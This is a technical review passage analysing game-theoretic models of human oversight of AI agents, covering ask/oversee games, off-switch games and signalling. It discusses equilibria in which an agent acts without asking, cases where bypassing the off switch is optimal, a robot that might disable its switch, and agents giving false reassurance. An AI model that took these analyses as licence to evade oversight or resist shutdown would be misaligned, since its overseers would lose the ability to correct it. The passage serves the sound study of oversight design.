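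The theorem's form of stability is weaker than an ordinary equilibrium because it considers only safe switches. In a state where the base agent might propose something unsafe, ask/oversee is the only safe combination, since the proposal goes through if either player switches. The theorem therefore excludes every switch in these states. Suppose the base agent is certain to propose an unsafe action, λ is 1.5, asking costs 1 and overseeing costs 2. Both players get −3 at ask/oversee and −2.5 if the human stops overseeing, so the human has a reason to switch. Ask/oversee still counts as stable under the theorem because this switch isn't safe.

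A larger penalty would remove that temptation, and Theorem 5 gives a size that is supposed to be sufficient:

λ > (cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ) × η).

The number η is a safety margin. Overman and Bayati assume that every joint policy that isn't perfectly safe commits a violation at some point with probability at least η. They conclude that every joint policy with the highest possible value is safe.

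The margin fails for randomised policies in a task with only one risky step. An AI that asks 99.9% or even 99.99% of the time isn't perfectly safe. The probability of a violation can be arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, so no positive η works for all of these policies.

If the danger keeps recurring, the margin can hold, but discounting then causes a problem for the proof. For example, suppose an agent runs a clean-up script every day indefinitely, with a 1% chance of a harmful deletion each time. Asking costs 1, overseeing costs 2 and γ is 0.9. The only safe policy is to ask and oversee every day. Under any other fixed policy, even one that rarely skips a request, a harmful deletion eventually happens with probability 1. So η is 1, and the theorem's threshold for λ is 3/0.1, or 30.

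If λ is 100, well above the threshold, asking and overseeing every day loses 3 a day, or 30 in total after discounting. Never doing either loses an average of 1 a day in penalties, or 10 in total. The unsafe policy therefore has the higher value, and the theorem's conclusion is false here. The proof goes wrong where it assigns any unsafe policy a loss of at least λ × η, which would be 100. That would be right if the violation came immediately, but the first harmful deletion typically comes after many days, when discounting has made it count for very little. For this agent, the penalty has to exceed 300 for the safe policy to have the higher value.

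The theorem holds if η is replaced with the smallest expected discounted number of violations under any unsafe deterministic joint policy. This works because, when both players share a reward, at least one of the best joint policies is deterministic, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. In the example, the replacement value is 0.1, which gives the correct threshold of 300. A large enough penalty therefore does make the best joint policy safe, as long as a safe policy exists. But to set that penalty, the designer needs to know how rare and how delayed the violations are, and rare failures are the hardest to measure.

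Theorem 3 bounds how much worse the system does its original task when it is corrected. It assumes that each correction loses at most ε of the value the base agent would have achieved by carrying on, as measured by its original reward. The total loss is then at most ε/(1 − γ). This follows from a standard result that writes the difference in value between two policies as a discounted sum of per-step losses. The bound applies only if the system never shuts down, and it can be very loose. In a gridworld from the earlier version of the paper, the base agent's return was about 5.2 and γ was 0.99. If each correction lost at most 0.05, the bound would allow a total loss of 5, nearly the whole return. Since Overman and Bayati assume that the human may not know the original reward, it is unclear how anyone would check that ε is small.

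### Why the players may never start asking

Under the shared reward, it is an equilibrium for the AI always to play and the human always to trust, however large the penalty λ. As in the asking game, a player who switches alone only lowers the shared reward, provided that asking and overseeing each subtract from it.

The convergence theorem for Markov potential games doesn't rule this out. Leonardos and colleagues study independent policy gradient, in which each player repeatedly adjusts its own policy in the direction that most increases its own value. They prove that the players reach an ε-equilibrium within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², or 1/ε⁶ if they have to estimate the direction from samples. They also point out that equilibria can differ in value, and that the method may reach one that doesn't maximize the potential. So learning may not reach the best safe policy or the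 best policy overall, which Theorems 2 and 5 describe.

Which outcome the players reach depends on where they start. Suppose that, in a single decision, going ahead without oversight loses 30 on average, and asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 3. Asking is better for the AI only if the human oversees more than 10% of the time, and overseeing is better for the human only if the AI asks more than 10% of the time. If both follow the exact gradient at the same speed, they end at play/trust when their starting rates of asking and overseeing add up to less than 20%, and at ask/oversee when they add up to more than 20%.

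So play/trust is unlikely if both players begin by choosing at random. It is much more likely if the agent already works mostly on its own and the user has stopped paying attention. If overseeing lowers the human's payoff only after a request, as in the game Tong studied, the boundary falls from 20% to about 11%, so a few early requests can more easily establish the habit of asking.

A designer could deal with this by starting both players with high rates of asking and overseeing, but that is a choice about training, and the potential doesn't guarantee it.

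### Experiments with a shared reward

Overman and Bayati test the shared reward in two settings. In Lavaland, an agent first learns an efficient route across a grid, and the researchers then add patches of lava, some of them on that route. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human picks at random from the moves that avoid the lava, without knowing where the agent is trying to go. After training, the agent asks and the human oversees near the lava, while elsewhere the agent mostly plays and the human mostly trusts. The agent reaches its goal without entering the lava.

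This shows that a human who knows only what is dangerous can make a fixed agent safe. In the similar gridworld from the earlier version of the paper, the detours also made the agent less efficient at its original task. But the players were unlikely to get stuck at play/trust. The penalty there was 50 for a violation, 0.1 for asking and 0.05 for overseeing. If the next move is certain to be unsafe, then ignoring effects on later steps, asking becomes worthwhile once the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time. These players began with high rates of asking and overseeing, far from the region that leads to play/trust.

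The larger experiment uses 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of tasks in which AI agents use software tools and the user's instructions leave out something important. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, converted each scenario into a set of about ten states, including two risky decisions on average. Overman and Bayati used 114 scenarios for training and 30 for testing. At a risky decision, acting without oversight had a 70–95% chance of a penalty between 18 and 50. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 3 at every step, chosen to make selective oversight the best strategy.

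In one scenario, a user hosting a party wants the agent to give smart-lock access to everyone invited by email. The user hasn't made clear which emails count as invitations or when the access should end. Asking and overseeing at just these two points gives an expected reward of about 21. Doing both at every step gives about −18, and never doing either gives −32.

Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the game, one as the AI and the other as the human, and each learned separately. Across ten successful runs, the AI's average ask rate was 99% at risky states and 4% at safe ones, and the simulated human's oversight rates were nearly 100% and 3%. The ask rate at safe states varied from 0% to 19% between runs. These results cover only successful runs, so they don't measure how often training works.

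Even before training, the ask rate and the oversight rate were both around 85% at risky states, but only between 40% and 50% at safe ones. The AI had instructions to ask when a task was ambiguous or an action could be risky, and the simulated human had similar advice. The descriptions of risky states could also point out the missing information, for instance that the user gave a start time for the party but no end time. So the models mainly learned to stop asking and overseeing at safe states. The experiment is good evidence that two models can learn to be selective, but it is little evidence about whether they would start asking if they began at play/trust.

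It also isn't a close test of the convergence theorem. Leonardos and colleagues assume that each player has a separate probability for every action in every state, and adjusts these probabilities by following the gradient of its long-run value. The language models instead learned from the reward at each step. That worked because the penalty for a violation arrived in the same step as the decision that caused it. If an agent deletes a file that nobody misses for a month, the reward for that step doesn't reflect the harm.

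Small lapses seem to have lowered the reward substantially. During training, each choice had a 10% chance of being random so that the models would explore, and the average reward late in training was 3.1. In tests on the held-out scenarios, where the models always took their preferred action, it was 8.6. Overman and Bayati attribute the gap to random choices, such as playing when it would have been safer to ask. A tired user may make similar mistakes, but the experiment included no real users. The simulated human learned from the same reward as the AI, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when a person finds the requests more tiring, or values the corrections differently, than the designer assumed.

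## Oversight over many steps with unequal rewards

A shared reward makes any oversight task a Markov potential game. When the user and the agent have separate rewards, applying the cycle test to each step isn't enough to establish that the whole task is one. Leonardos and colleagues showed that a game can have an exact potential at every step and still have none as a whole.

### A potential at every step but not overall

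Suppose a project contains a faulty setting that makes an agent's commands risky until the user corrects it. The task has two states, "faulty" and "fixed". In the faulty state, the players face the asking game with a = 1, q = 1 and c = 2, and they each gain 10 from a correction. Because these gains are equal, this state has an exact potential. If the agent asks and the user oversees, the user corrects the setting and the task moves to the fixed state, where both players' payoffs are zero. Otherwise the setting stays faulty and the players face the same choice again. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff repeated forever is worth ten times a single payoff.

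If each player does the same thing every time, their long-run values are as follows, with the AI's first.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | (0, 0) | (0, −20) |
| **AI asks** | (−10, −10) | (9, 7) |

The gains around the four cells, starting with the AI's move from play to ask, are −10, 17, −9 and 20. They add up to 18 rather than zero, so the task has no exact potential.

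In a single round, overseeing lowers the user's payoff by 2 whether or not the agent asks, so this loss cancels out of the cycle sum. Over the whole task, overseeing lowers the user's payoff by 2 if the agent asks, because the first correction ends the task, and by 20 if the agent never asks. The agent's choice now changes the user's loss from overseeing, and the agent bears none of that loss. For other values of q, c and a, the cycle sum is 9 × (q + c − a).

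Setting a = q + c makes that sum zero, but the task still has no exact potential. For instance, with a = 3, the cycle sum is −8.2 if the user chooses between trusting every time and overseeing half the time. In a one-shot game, checking definite actions is enough because a randomising player's payoff is an average of the payoffs from definite actions. Long-run values aren't averages of this kind, since randomising also changes how long the task lasts.

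Leonardos and colleagues give a more extreme example with two states. The first player receives 2 per step in one state, and the second player receives 2 per step in the other. Their actions never affect the immediate reward, so each state has a potential. But the game stays in its current state if their actions match and switches if they differ, so the players are in effect playing matching pennies over which state to spend time in. The game is not a Markov potential game, because every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises and this one does not.

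Conversely, the whole game can have a potential even if one of its states doesn't. In another of their examples, the players compete directly in one state, then each receives the other's reward a step later, scaled up to offset the discount. Both end up with the sum of the two rewards, so the whole game has a potential.

### Conditions that guarantee a potential

Leonardos and colleagues prove that a potential at every state extends to the whole game under either of two further conditions. One is that the players' actions don't affect which state comes next. An agent drafting replies to unrelated emails might meet this condition if correcting one reply doesn't affect the next. The faulty setting violates it, and so does any correction with lasting effects.

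The other condition allows actions to affect later states, provided that no player can change the expected discounted total of their own private terms by changing policy. Private terms are the parts of a player's payoffs outside each state's potential. A shared reward meets this condition because there are no private terms. In the faulty-setting task, the agent's private term is the overseeing cost it doesn't bear, and the agent can change how long that term lasts.

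In later work on self-driving cars, Yan and Liu gave other conditions, on the rewards and on how states change (*Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A theorem in their follow-up, *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), covers players whose rewards and movements depend only on their own states and actions. The potential is then the sum of everyone's rewards. The proof also needs each player's policy to ignore the others' states, which the paper's definition of a policy doesn't require. If a driver reacts to another car's position, that car's choices affect the driver's reward. The theorem is little help with oversight, because the purpose of a correction is to let one player change what happens to the other.

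### Measuring the distance from a potential

*Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the maximum pairwise difference to games with many steps. When one player alone switches policy, the change in that player's long-run value may differ from the change in a candidate potential. The largest such gap, over all starting states, players and policies, measures how badly the candidate fits. The number α is the smallest value of this largest gap across a broad class of candidates. It is zero for a Markov potential game and finite for every game with finitely many states and actions.

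In the faulty-setting task, α is at least 4.5, because the four gaps on the trip round the cells must add up to 18.

If one joint policy maximises the best-fitting function from every starting state, it is an α-equilibrium. The same holds for any other function, with that function's largest gap in place of α.

Finding α is harder than finding the nearest one-shot potential game. Guo and colleagues simplify the search by considering only functions that are the long-run value of some reward, which gives an upper limit on α. In an oversight task with ten states, that reward has 40 unknown values, one for each combination of actions in each state. The optimisation is linear, but it has infinitely many constraints because the gap must be small for every randomised policy.

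Guo and colleagues also prove a bound on α for perturbed Markov team games, in which each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part of size at most κ per step. In these games, α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They note that their numerical estimates of α grow much more slowly than this bound as γ rises.

A simpler argument removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the limit on α. The private part of each player's reward adds up to at most κ/(1 − γ) over the whole game, so the player's value is always within that distance of the shared value. When a player switches policy, the change in its value therefore differs from the change in the shared value by at most 2κ/(1 − γ). Overman and Bayati use this step to prove one of the results below, but not to bound α. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, it lowers the limit on α from 10,000 to 100.

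Guo and colleagues give a separate limit for congestion games, in which players compete for resources and their combined use affects the next state. The limit grows with the number of states and resources and shrinks as the number of players rises, because each player has less influence over the state. It might suit many agents competing for one reviewer's time, but it doesn't help with one agent and one user.

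### Two relaxed guarantees

Overman and Bayati relax their protection theorem in two ways. The first assumes that the human's and the AI's long-run values never differ by more than G. If the AI gains more than 2G by playing instead of asking, the human gains as well, because the difference between the two values can change by at most 2G, from G in one direction to G in the other.

The result doesn't cover smaller gains, which may be the only ones available. In a single round of the recurring coding example, the two players' payoffs differ by at most 2, so the guarantee applies only if the AI gains more than 4. The AI can gain at most 1 by not asking, because a request lowers its payoff by 1, so the guarantee never applies.

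G also depends on payoffs that don't affect anyone's choices. If the human received an extra reward of 1 at every step, regardless of what anyone did, G could rise by as much as 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, even though no one's incentives would change.

The second relaxation applies to perturbed team games and needs neither an exact potential nor the ask-burden assumption. If the AI doesn't lose by switching from ask to play in one state, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ). The proof adds four distances of κ/(1 − γ), one for each player before and after the switch.

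Overman and Bayati apply this to a version of Lavaland, their grid with patches of lava, in which the two players have different penalties. The AI loses 0.05 for each request, and the human loses 0.5 for each step of overseeing. Both lose 50 for a violation and 0.05 for each step taken. Overman and Bayati bound the private parts of the rewards by 0.5, and the base task has a discount factor of 0.99. The human's loss is then at most 4 × 0.5/0.01 = 200, equal to four immediate violations, so the guarantee provides no useful protection.

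### How much a better calculation recovers

No proof that uses only κ and γ can do much better. Suppose the AI's choice between asking and playing determines which of two plans it follows from the next step on. If it asks, the human chooses a plan with a shared reward of 0 per step, plus private rewards of −0.5 for the AI and 0.5 for the human. If it plays, it follows a plan with a shared reward of −1 per step, plus private rewards of 0.5 for the AI and −0.5 for the human. The AI gets −0.5 per step either way, so it loses nothing by playing, but the human's reward drops from 0.5 to −1.5 per step, a total loss of 198.

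Lavaland has more structure than that, and using it lowers the limit considerably.

| What the calculation uses | Largest loss allowed |
|---|---|
| κ = 0.5, as in the paper | 200 |
| A shared reward halfway between the two players' rewards | 100 |
| The actual range of the difference between their rewards | 55 |
| The same range, if every run ends within 30 steps | 14 |

The designer can choose which part of the rewards to call shared. Splitting each cost equally between the shared part and the private parts reduces κ to 0.25, which halves the limit without changing anyone's reward.

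The third row avoids the split. At any step, the human's reward minus the AI's is lowest, at −0.5, when the human oversees and the AI doesn't ask. It is highest, at 0.05, when the AI asks and the human trusts. A switch can therefore change the discounted total of this difference by at most 0.55/0.01, or 55. If the switch doesn't lower the AI's discounted total reward, it can lower the human's by at most 55.

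This limit is still more than one violation. Reaching it would require an endless task in which a change in one state took the human from never overseeing to always overseeing, and the AI from always asking to never asking. The shortest route across Lavaland takes only 20 moves. Random corrections can lengthen the route, but if every run ended within 30 steps, the limit would be about 14, less than a third of a violation.

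These improvements require the violation penalty to be the same for both players. If the human lost 50 from a violation and the AI only 25, their rewards could differ by 25 in a single step. The third row's method would then allow a loss of more than 2,500. Yet an AI that loses 25 from stepping into lava still has a strong reason to ask when someone is likely to read the request. The bounds measure how far the rewards differ, so they can be useless even when both players want to avoid the same outcome.

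### Learning bounds over long tasks

Guo and colleagues also study whether players can learn an approximate equilibrium. They measure Nash regret, which is the largest gain any player could get by changing only their own policy, averaged over the rounds of training. When players adjust their policies in the direction of higher value, one of their bounds on this regret levels off at a multiple of α^(1/4)/(1 − γ)^(9/4) as training continues.

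The power of 1 − γ makes the bound very large for long tasks. In the unequal-cost version of Lavaland, with rewards divided by 50 so that the penalty for a violation is 1, the best choice of shared reward gives an α of at most 0.55. With this α and the most favourable value for how the starting states are spread, the bound allows a gain of about 650,000, although no gain in this game can exceed about 100.

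Learning can still work well. In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, 16 players repeatedly vote on a project, with private rewards of up to 1 per step and a discount of 0.99. The formula for α gives a limit of 20,000, although no player could earn more than about 200 in total. The policies still settled, with nearly everyone approving the project when excitement about it was high. Guo and colleagues say that their regret bounds can be loose, and a plot shows a large gap between the bound and the measured regret.

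Exact potentials don't remove the problem with long horizons. Leonardos and colleagues give a number of training rounds sufficient to reach an ε-equilibrium. This number grows in proportion to the number of states and to 1/(1 − γ)⁵. For Lavaland's 120 squares, their bound requires at least 76 trillion rounds to guarantee that nobody can gain more than the penalty for one violation, while Overman and Bayati trained for 5,000. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that doesn't explicitly depend on the number of states.

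The one-shot bounds of Candogan and colleagues are even less suited to these tasks, because applying them requires treating each complete policy as a single action. With ten states and two actions in each, a player has 1,024 deterministic policies, and two players have 1,048,576 combinations. The better-response guarantee multiplies the largest gap by the number of combinations, so the gap would have to be below about one millionth to ensure a 1-equilibrium. In Lavaland, which has about 10⁷² combinations, it would have to be below about 10⁻⁷².

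Other one-shot results have a similar problem. In the near-potential analysis by Anagnostides and colleagues, the learning rate has to shrink as the total number of actions grows. The actions here are policies, which total 2,048 with ten states and double with each additional state. Methods designed for Markov games avoid this growth by adjusting each state's probabilities separately.

Recent work tries to reduce the effect of α on learning. In the analysis by Guo and colleagues, players follow their own rewards, so each round of training may lower the potential slightly, and the bound has to allow for this. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) considers games where the approximate potential is the long-run value of a common function of states and actions. If players learn from estimates of that function instead of their own rewards,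 the proof that the potential improves doesn't need α, which enters only at the end, when the proof converts the result into what each player could gain. A designer could train an AI this way, but a tired user will still respond to their own rewards.

*Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) studies games in continuous time and finds an approximate potential. The error depends on a constant determined only by how the players interact, and the potential is exact when that constant is zero. *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games* (2024) uses near-potential functions to describe the region around the equilibria where learning ends up, even if it doesn't settle at one of them.

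### The run with unequal costs

Overman and Bayati trained the two players in the unequal-cost version of Lavaland for 5,000 iterations. By the end, the AI asked at about 40% of steps, the human oversaw at about 32%, and there were no violations. They present this as reflecting their perturbed-reward result. But a bound that allows a loss of 200 would also be consistent with several violations, so the run is a weak test of that result.

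The shared penalty explains the outcome better. If the AI stops asking in some state and this leads to a violation, it loses the same 50 as the human. Even in an endless task, stopping saves the AI at most 5 from fewer requests and 5 from fewer steps. So if stopping doesn't lower the AI's value, it can add at most 0.2 violations on average, after discounting. In a task of 30 steps, the limit is about 0.05.

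The human has more to gain from skipping oversight, but still not enough to make it worthwhile. Overseeing at all 30 steps reduces the human's reward by about 13, while a single violation reduces it by 50.

As in the earlier gridworld with a shared reward, the players were unlikely to get stuck at play/trust. Before a move that is certain to be unsafe, the AI does better by asking if the human oversees more than about 0.1% of the time, and the human does better by overseeing if the AI asks more than about 1% of the time. Overman and Bayati report that the AI asked and the human oversaw often early in training, so each had a good reason to continue.

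They attribute the difference between the 40% and 32% rates to the penalty for overseeing being ten times the penalty for asking. That is plausible, but the penalties can't explain all the changes. In the shared-reward run, where both actions had a penalty of 0.1, the two rates settled at 28.2%. The human oversaw more often in the new run, even though the penalty for overseeing was five times as large. The new run also used lower learning rates, which may have left some unnecessary oversight in place.

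The AI asked more often than the human oversaw, so some requests went unread. These did not lower the human's reward, because in this run the human was penalized for overseeing but not for being asked. Both players received the same penalty for a violation. The experiment therefore shows that learning can cope with different penalties for attention when the players agree about the danger. This is a much easier case than one where a user and an agent disagree about whether an action is harmful.

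## Shared payoffs with private information

A user and an agent can disagree about whether an action is harmful because they value its results differently, or because one knows something the other doesn't. Giving them the same payoff removes the difference in values but not the difference in knowledge. The shared payoff is still an exact potential, but they can allow a harmful action because neither sees the whole situation.

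### Potentials for players who know different things

In a Bayesian game, the state of the world is random, and each player observes part of it and then acts. A player's strategy lists an action for everything the player might observe. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in these strategies.

Ui's *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (2008) follows van Heumen and colleagues in defining a Bayesian potential game as one whose payoffs have an exact potential in every state. Averaging that potential over the states gives an exact potential for the plans, so the plans that maximise the average form an equilibrium.

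When the players' payoffs differ, private information can destroy a potential. Suppose a correction is worth 6 to the AI and 10 to the human in one state, and 10 to the AI and 6 to the human in another, equally likely state. If neither player can tell the states apart, both expect to gain 8, and the asking game has an exact potential. If the AI can tell them apart, it can plan to ask only in the state where it gains 6. Comparing that plan with never asking gives a cycle sum of 2 rather than 0, so the game no longer has an exact potential. (In the auctions that Bichler and colleagues tested, private information instead brought the games closer to a potential.) With a shared payoff, private information can't destroy the potential, because both players gain the same amount in every state.

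### Why uncertainty makes deferring worthwhile

In the simplest case, the human knows everything relevant and the AI doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's payoff is the human's utility, which is 0 if the robot is switched off. Only the human knows what the action is worth.

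Suppose a clean-up script is worth 6 to the user with probability 80% and −10 with probability 20%. Running it at once gives an average of 2.8. Waiting for the user's decision gives 4.8, because the user allows the script when it helps and stops it when it doesn't, which prevents an average loss of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might also harm.

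Waiting helps only because the user's decision carries information. If the switch were pressed at random, waiting would never be better than both acting and switching off. Mistakes by the user make waiting less valuable. If the user chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting gives an average payoff of 4.8 − 6.8e, which beats acting only if e is below 29%. If the robot is 98% sure that the script is worth 6, the limit drops to about 3%, so a confident robot has little reason to defer to a user who makes mistakes.

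Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting is

σ² × s − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess),

where s is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. Uncertainty and a discerning human both favour waiting. Their example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

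In the paper's simulations, a designer can make the robot defer more by making it less certain, but more uncertainty than the evidence justifies also makes the robot less useful. This loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose between.

The model makes two assumptions that matter in practice. The first is that asking loses the robot nothing and the human reads every request, so the players can't get stuck at play/trust. In the example, a robot that lost more than 2 by asking would run the script without asking. The second is that the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

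### When each side knows something

An agent that has read a codebase usually knows things its user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared payoff and the free requests but lets each player see only part of the state. In one example, a user who wants to delete some files knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

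| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from a request. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the user refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, for an overall average of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user's answers stay the same but the average rises to 7/4. Legacy code sometimes runs on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly, but the pair now gains the 3 from running it on version 1.0, which the user would have refused. This is the only optimal pair of plans, so even a perfectly rational user with the same payoff as the AI does better when the AI sometimes bypasses the off switch.

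Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the human knows everything the AI knows about the state, and that never asking is optimal if the AI knows everything the human knows. They also show that giving the human more information, or limiting what the AI can see, can lead to less asking. One variant of the example has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

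| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

A user who can't distinguish version 1.0 from 1.1 agrees only on 2.0. The AI then always asks, and the average payoff is 1. A user who sees the full version number can refuse on 1.0, which blocks the one disastrous combination (type B on 1.0), and still agree to type B on 1.1. This works best if the AI runs type A without asking, because the user's refusals on 1.0 would otherwise block type A too. The average payoff then rises to 4/3, and the AI asks half as often.

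Limiting what the AI can observe can also make it ask less. In another example, an assistant that can tell whether a codebase has few, some or many bugs asks before fixing them if there are few or some. If it can't distinguish some from many, it asks only when there are few, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3. The AI asked less in both examples, but the players did better in one and worse in the other, so how often an AI asks is a poor measure of how well oversight works when the payoff is shared. Garber and colleagues add that less asking may still be a concern if the payoff leaves out some of what the human values.

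Letting the AI send messages also has mixed effects. If it can report everything it has seen, always asking is optimal again. In the file-deletion example, that would raise the average to 2. But with a limited set of messages, Garber and colleagues show that adding one more can take the AI from always asking to almost never asking. In their construction, the extra message lets the AI tell the human which of two rare cases has occurred, and the AI handles the common case alone. (With their payoffs, this plan actually ties with one that always asks, but reducing two of the losses by a quarter breaks the tie.)

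These results assume that the human draws the right conclusion from a request. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores what the request reveals and decides from their own observations alone. Giving this human better information can lower the average payoff, which never happens when both players choose the best joint plan.

### A warning that changes nothing

Tong shows how much such a human can lose. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. The robot and its operator share the same payoff from the retrieval, which averages 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is failing, because the load may fall. The robot's sensors can detect which is true, but the operator knows only that the chance of a hazard is 30%. Asking the operator lowers the shared payoff by 100, while overseeing does not itself lower it. Stopping the retrieval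 gives a payoff of 0.

The operator has private information too. Some operators care about the hazard as described, while others would never prefer to stop the retrieval. The robot assigns equal probability to each kind. The operator in the example cares about the hazard.

Suppose the operator treats a request as routine and learns nothing from it. The operator then expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it if asked. The robot detects the failing bracket, but asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the operator's decision. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking, and the harm occurs.

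Tong derives two thresholds, b* and q*, which have nothing to do with the correction gains b_A and b_H or the burden q in the asking game. The threshold q* is the chance of a hazard above which this operator would intervene without learning anything from the request. At q*, the retrieval is worth zero on average:

430 × (1 − q*) − 840 × q* = 0, so q* = 430/1270, or about 0.34.

The actual chance of 30% is just below this.

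Now suppose both players understand that the robot asks only when it detects a hazard. A request then tells the operator that the retrieval is worth −840, and an operator who cares will stop it. The robot doesn't know whether the operator cares, so b* is the probability of caring above which asking is worthwhile:

840 × b* = 100, so b* = 100/840, or about 0.12.

The robot's estimate is 50%, well above b*. The chance of a hazard affects how often asking helps, but it doesn't affect b*, because the robot asks only when the hazard is present. Compared with never asking, the average gain is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

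The average gains for four combinations of plans show the same trap as the asking game.

| | Operator ignores requests | Operator acts on requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot never asks** | 0 | 0 |
| **Robot asks about hazards** | −30 | 96 |

There is an equilibrium in which the robot never asks and the operator ignores requests. There is another in which the robot asks about hazards and the operator acts on requests, and both are better off in this one. The robot does better by asking about hazards only if it expects the operator to act on requests with probability above 30/126, or about 24%.

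### Whether to believe a request

Economists have studied a similar problem with cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives an example in which a firm and a worker both want her placed in a job that suits her ability. She can say whether her ability is high or low, and the firm can believe her. But there is also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the firm ignores what she says, so she has no reason to say anything informative. Such an equilibrium exists in every cheap-talk game, even when the players' interests coincide (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*).

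Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd in this example, because people who share a language start with a statement's usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The worker's claim is credible because she wants the firm to think her ability is high only if it is. If she wanted the demanding job whatever her ability, the firm would learn nothing from her claim.

Tong's robot passes the test easily, partly because there is a penalty for asking. When the shelf is sound, asking lowers the payoff by at least 100 whatever the operator does, so a request can be worthwhile only if there is a hazard. An operator who knows the payoffs and trusts the robot's sensors can therefore work out what a request means, even without an agreed protocol. The failure can happen only if the operator doesn't know the payoffs, doubts the sensors or doesn't think it through.

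A request may not signal danger, because a fixed rule may trigger it regardless of danger or a developer may have rewarded the agent for asking. Suppose the robot always asks when there is a hazard but also asks in some safe cases. If the chance of a hazard is 30%, the operator should stop the retrieval when the robot asks, unless it asks in more than 84% of safe cases. If the chance is only 1%, that limit falls to about 2%. Frequent false alarms therefore do the most damage where hazards are rare. Tong suggests keeping requests scarce so that they stay informative.

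An agent's reassurance is harder to believe than its warning, because an agent that loses when a human stops its work has a reason to call an action safe whether or not it is, like the worker who wants the demanding job regardless of ability.

### Two ways out over repeated rounds

If a hazard persists from one round to the next, an operator who ignores requests may still learn about it. Tong describes two ways this can happen.

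In passive learning, the robot keeps going ahead without asking, and the operator learns from the results. When the bracket is failing, 90% of retrievals end with a fallen stack or a dropped item, which never happens with a sound shelf. The other 10% look normal, but results of this kind are twice as likely with a failing bracket as with a sound one. Even such a result raises the operator's estimate of a hazard from 30% to 46%, above q*. One round is therefore always enough here, with an average loss of 840.

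Learning takes longer when harm is rare. If a retrieval gained 1,700 without an accident and lost 23,700 with one, and the chance of an accident were 5% on a sound shelf and 10% on a failing one, the averages would still be 430 and −840. Tong's general bounds would then put the average time to cross q* between about 9 and 42 rounds, and the operator would lose 840 on average in each of them.

In active signalling, the robot asks whenever it detects the hazard, even though the operator will ignore the first request. Tong assumes that the operator chooses whether to oversee before taking the request into account, but believes the request by the next round. The loss in the first round is therefore 840 plus the 100 for asking. After that, an operator who cares stops the retrieval each time, and the loss is only 100 per round. If the operator doesn't care, the robot wastes 100 in every round.

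With a discount factor of γ, signalling beats going ahead forever if the chance that the operator cares is above b*/γ, which is about 0.13 for γ = 0.9. At the robot's estimate of 50%, the average gain is (0.5 × 0.9 × 840 − 100)/0.1 = 2,780 once the robot has detected the hazard. The robot could do better by no longer asking once an operator has shown that they don't care.

Tong does not settle how the two methods compare. In the warehouse example, the first request is wasted because the result of the first retrieval would have persuaded the operator by the next round. When accidents are rare, the same request could prevent many rounds of harm.

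A robot that places little weight on the future won't accept the loss from that first request. In the example, if γ is below about 0.24, the robot does better never to ask. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017) finds the same pattern in a different signalling game, where impatient players can remain in an equilibrium in which nobody sends the informative signal.

### What a shared payoff still guarantees

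In Tong's game, as in any finite game with a shared payoff, a best joint plan exists and is an equilibrium. But players who improve their own plans one at a time may never reach it. Ui relates this to Roy Radner's 1962 distinction between the best plans for a team and plans that are only "person-by-person maximal", which no member can improve alone. Never asking, paired with ignoring requests, is person-by-person maximal.

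Radner also found a condition under which the difference disappears. If actions vary continuously and the potential is concave (curves downwards in every direction) in every state, then under some technical conditions, plans are optimal if no player can improve them by slightly changing their own. Asking and overseeing don't meet this condition, even if players can vary how often they do each. The value of one depends on the other, so the potential has a saddle between the two equilibria and isn't concave.

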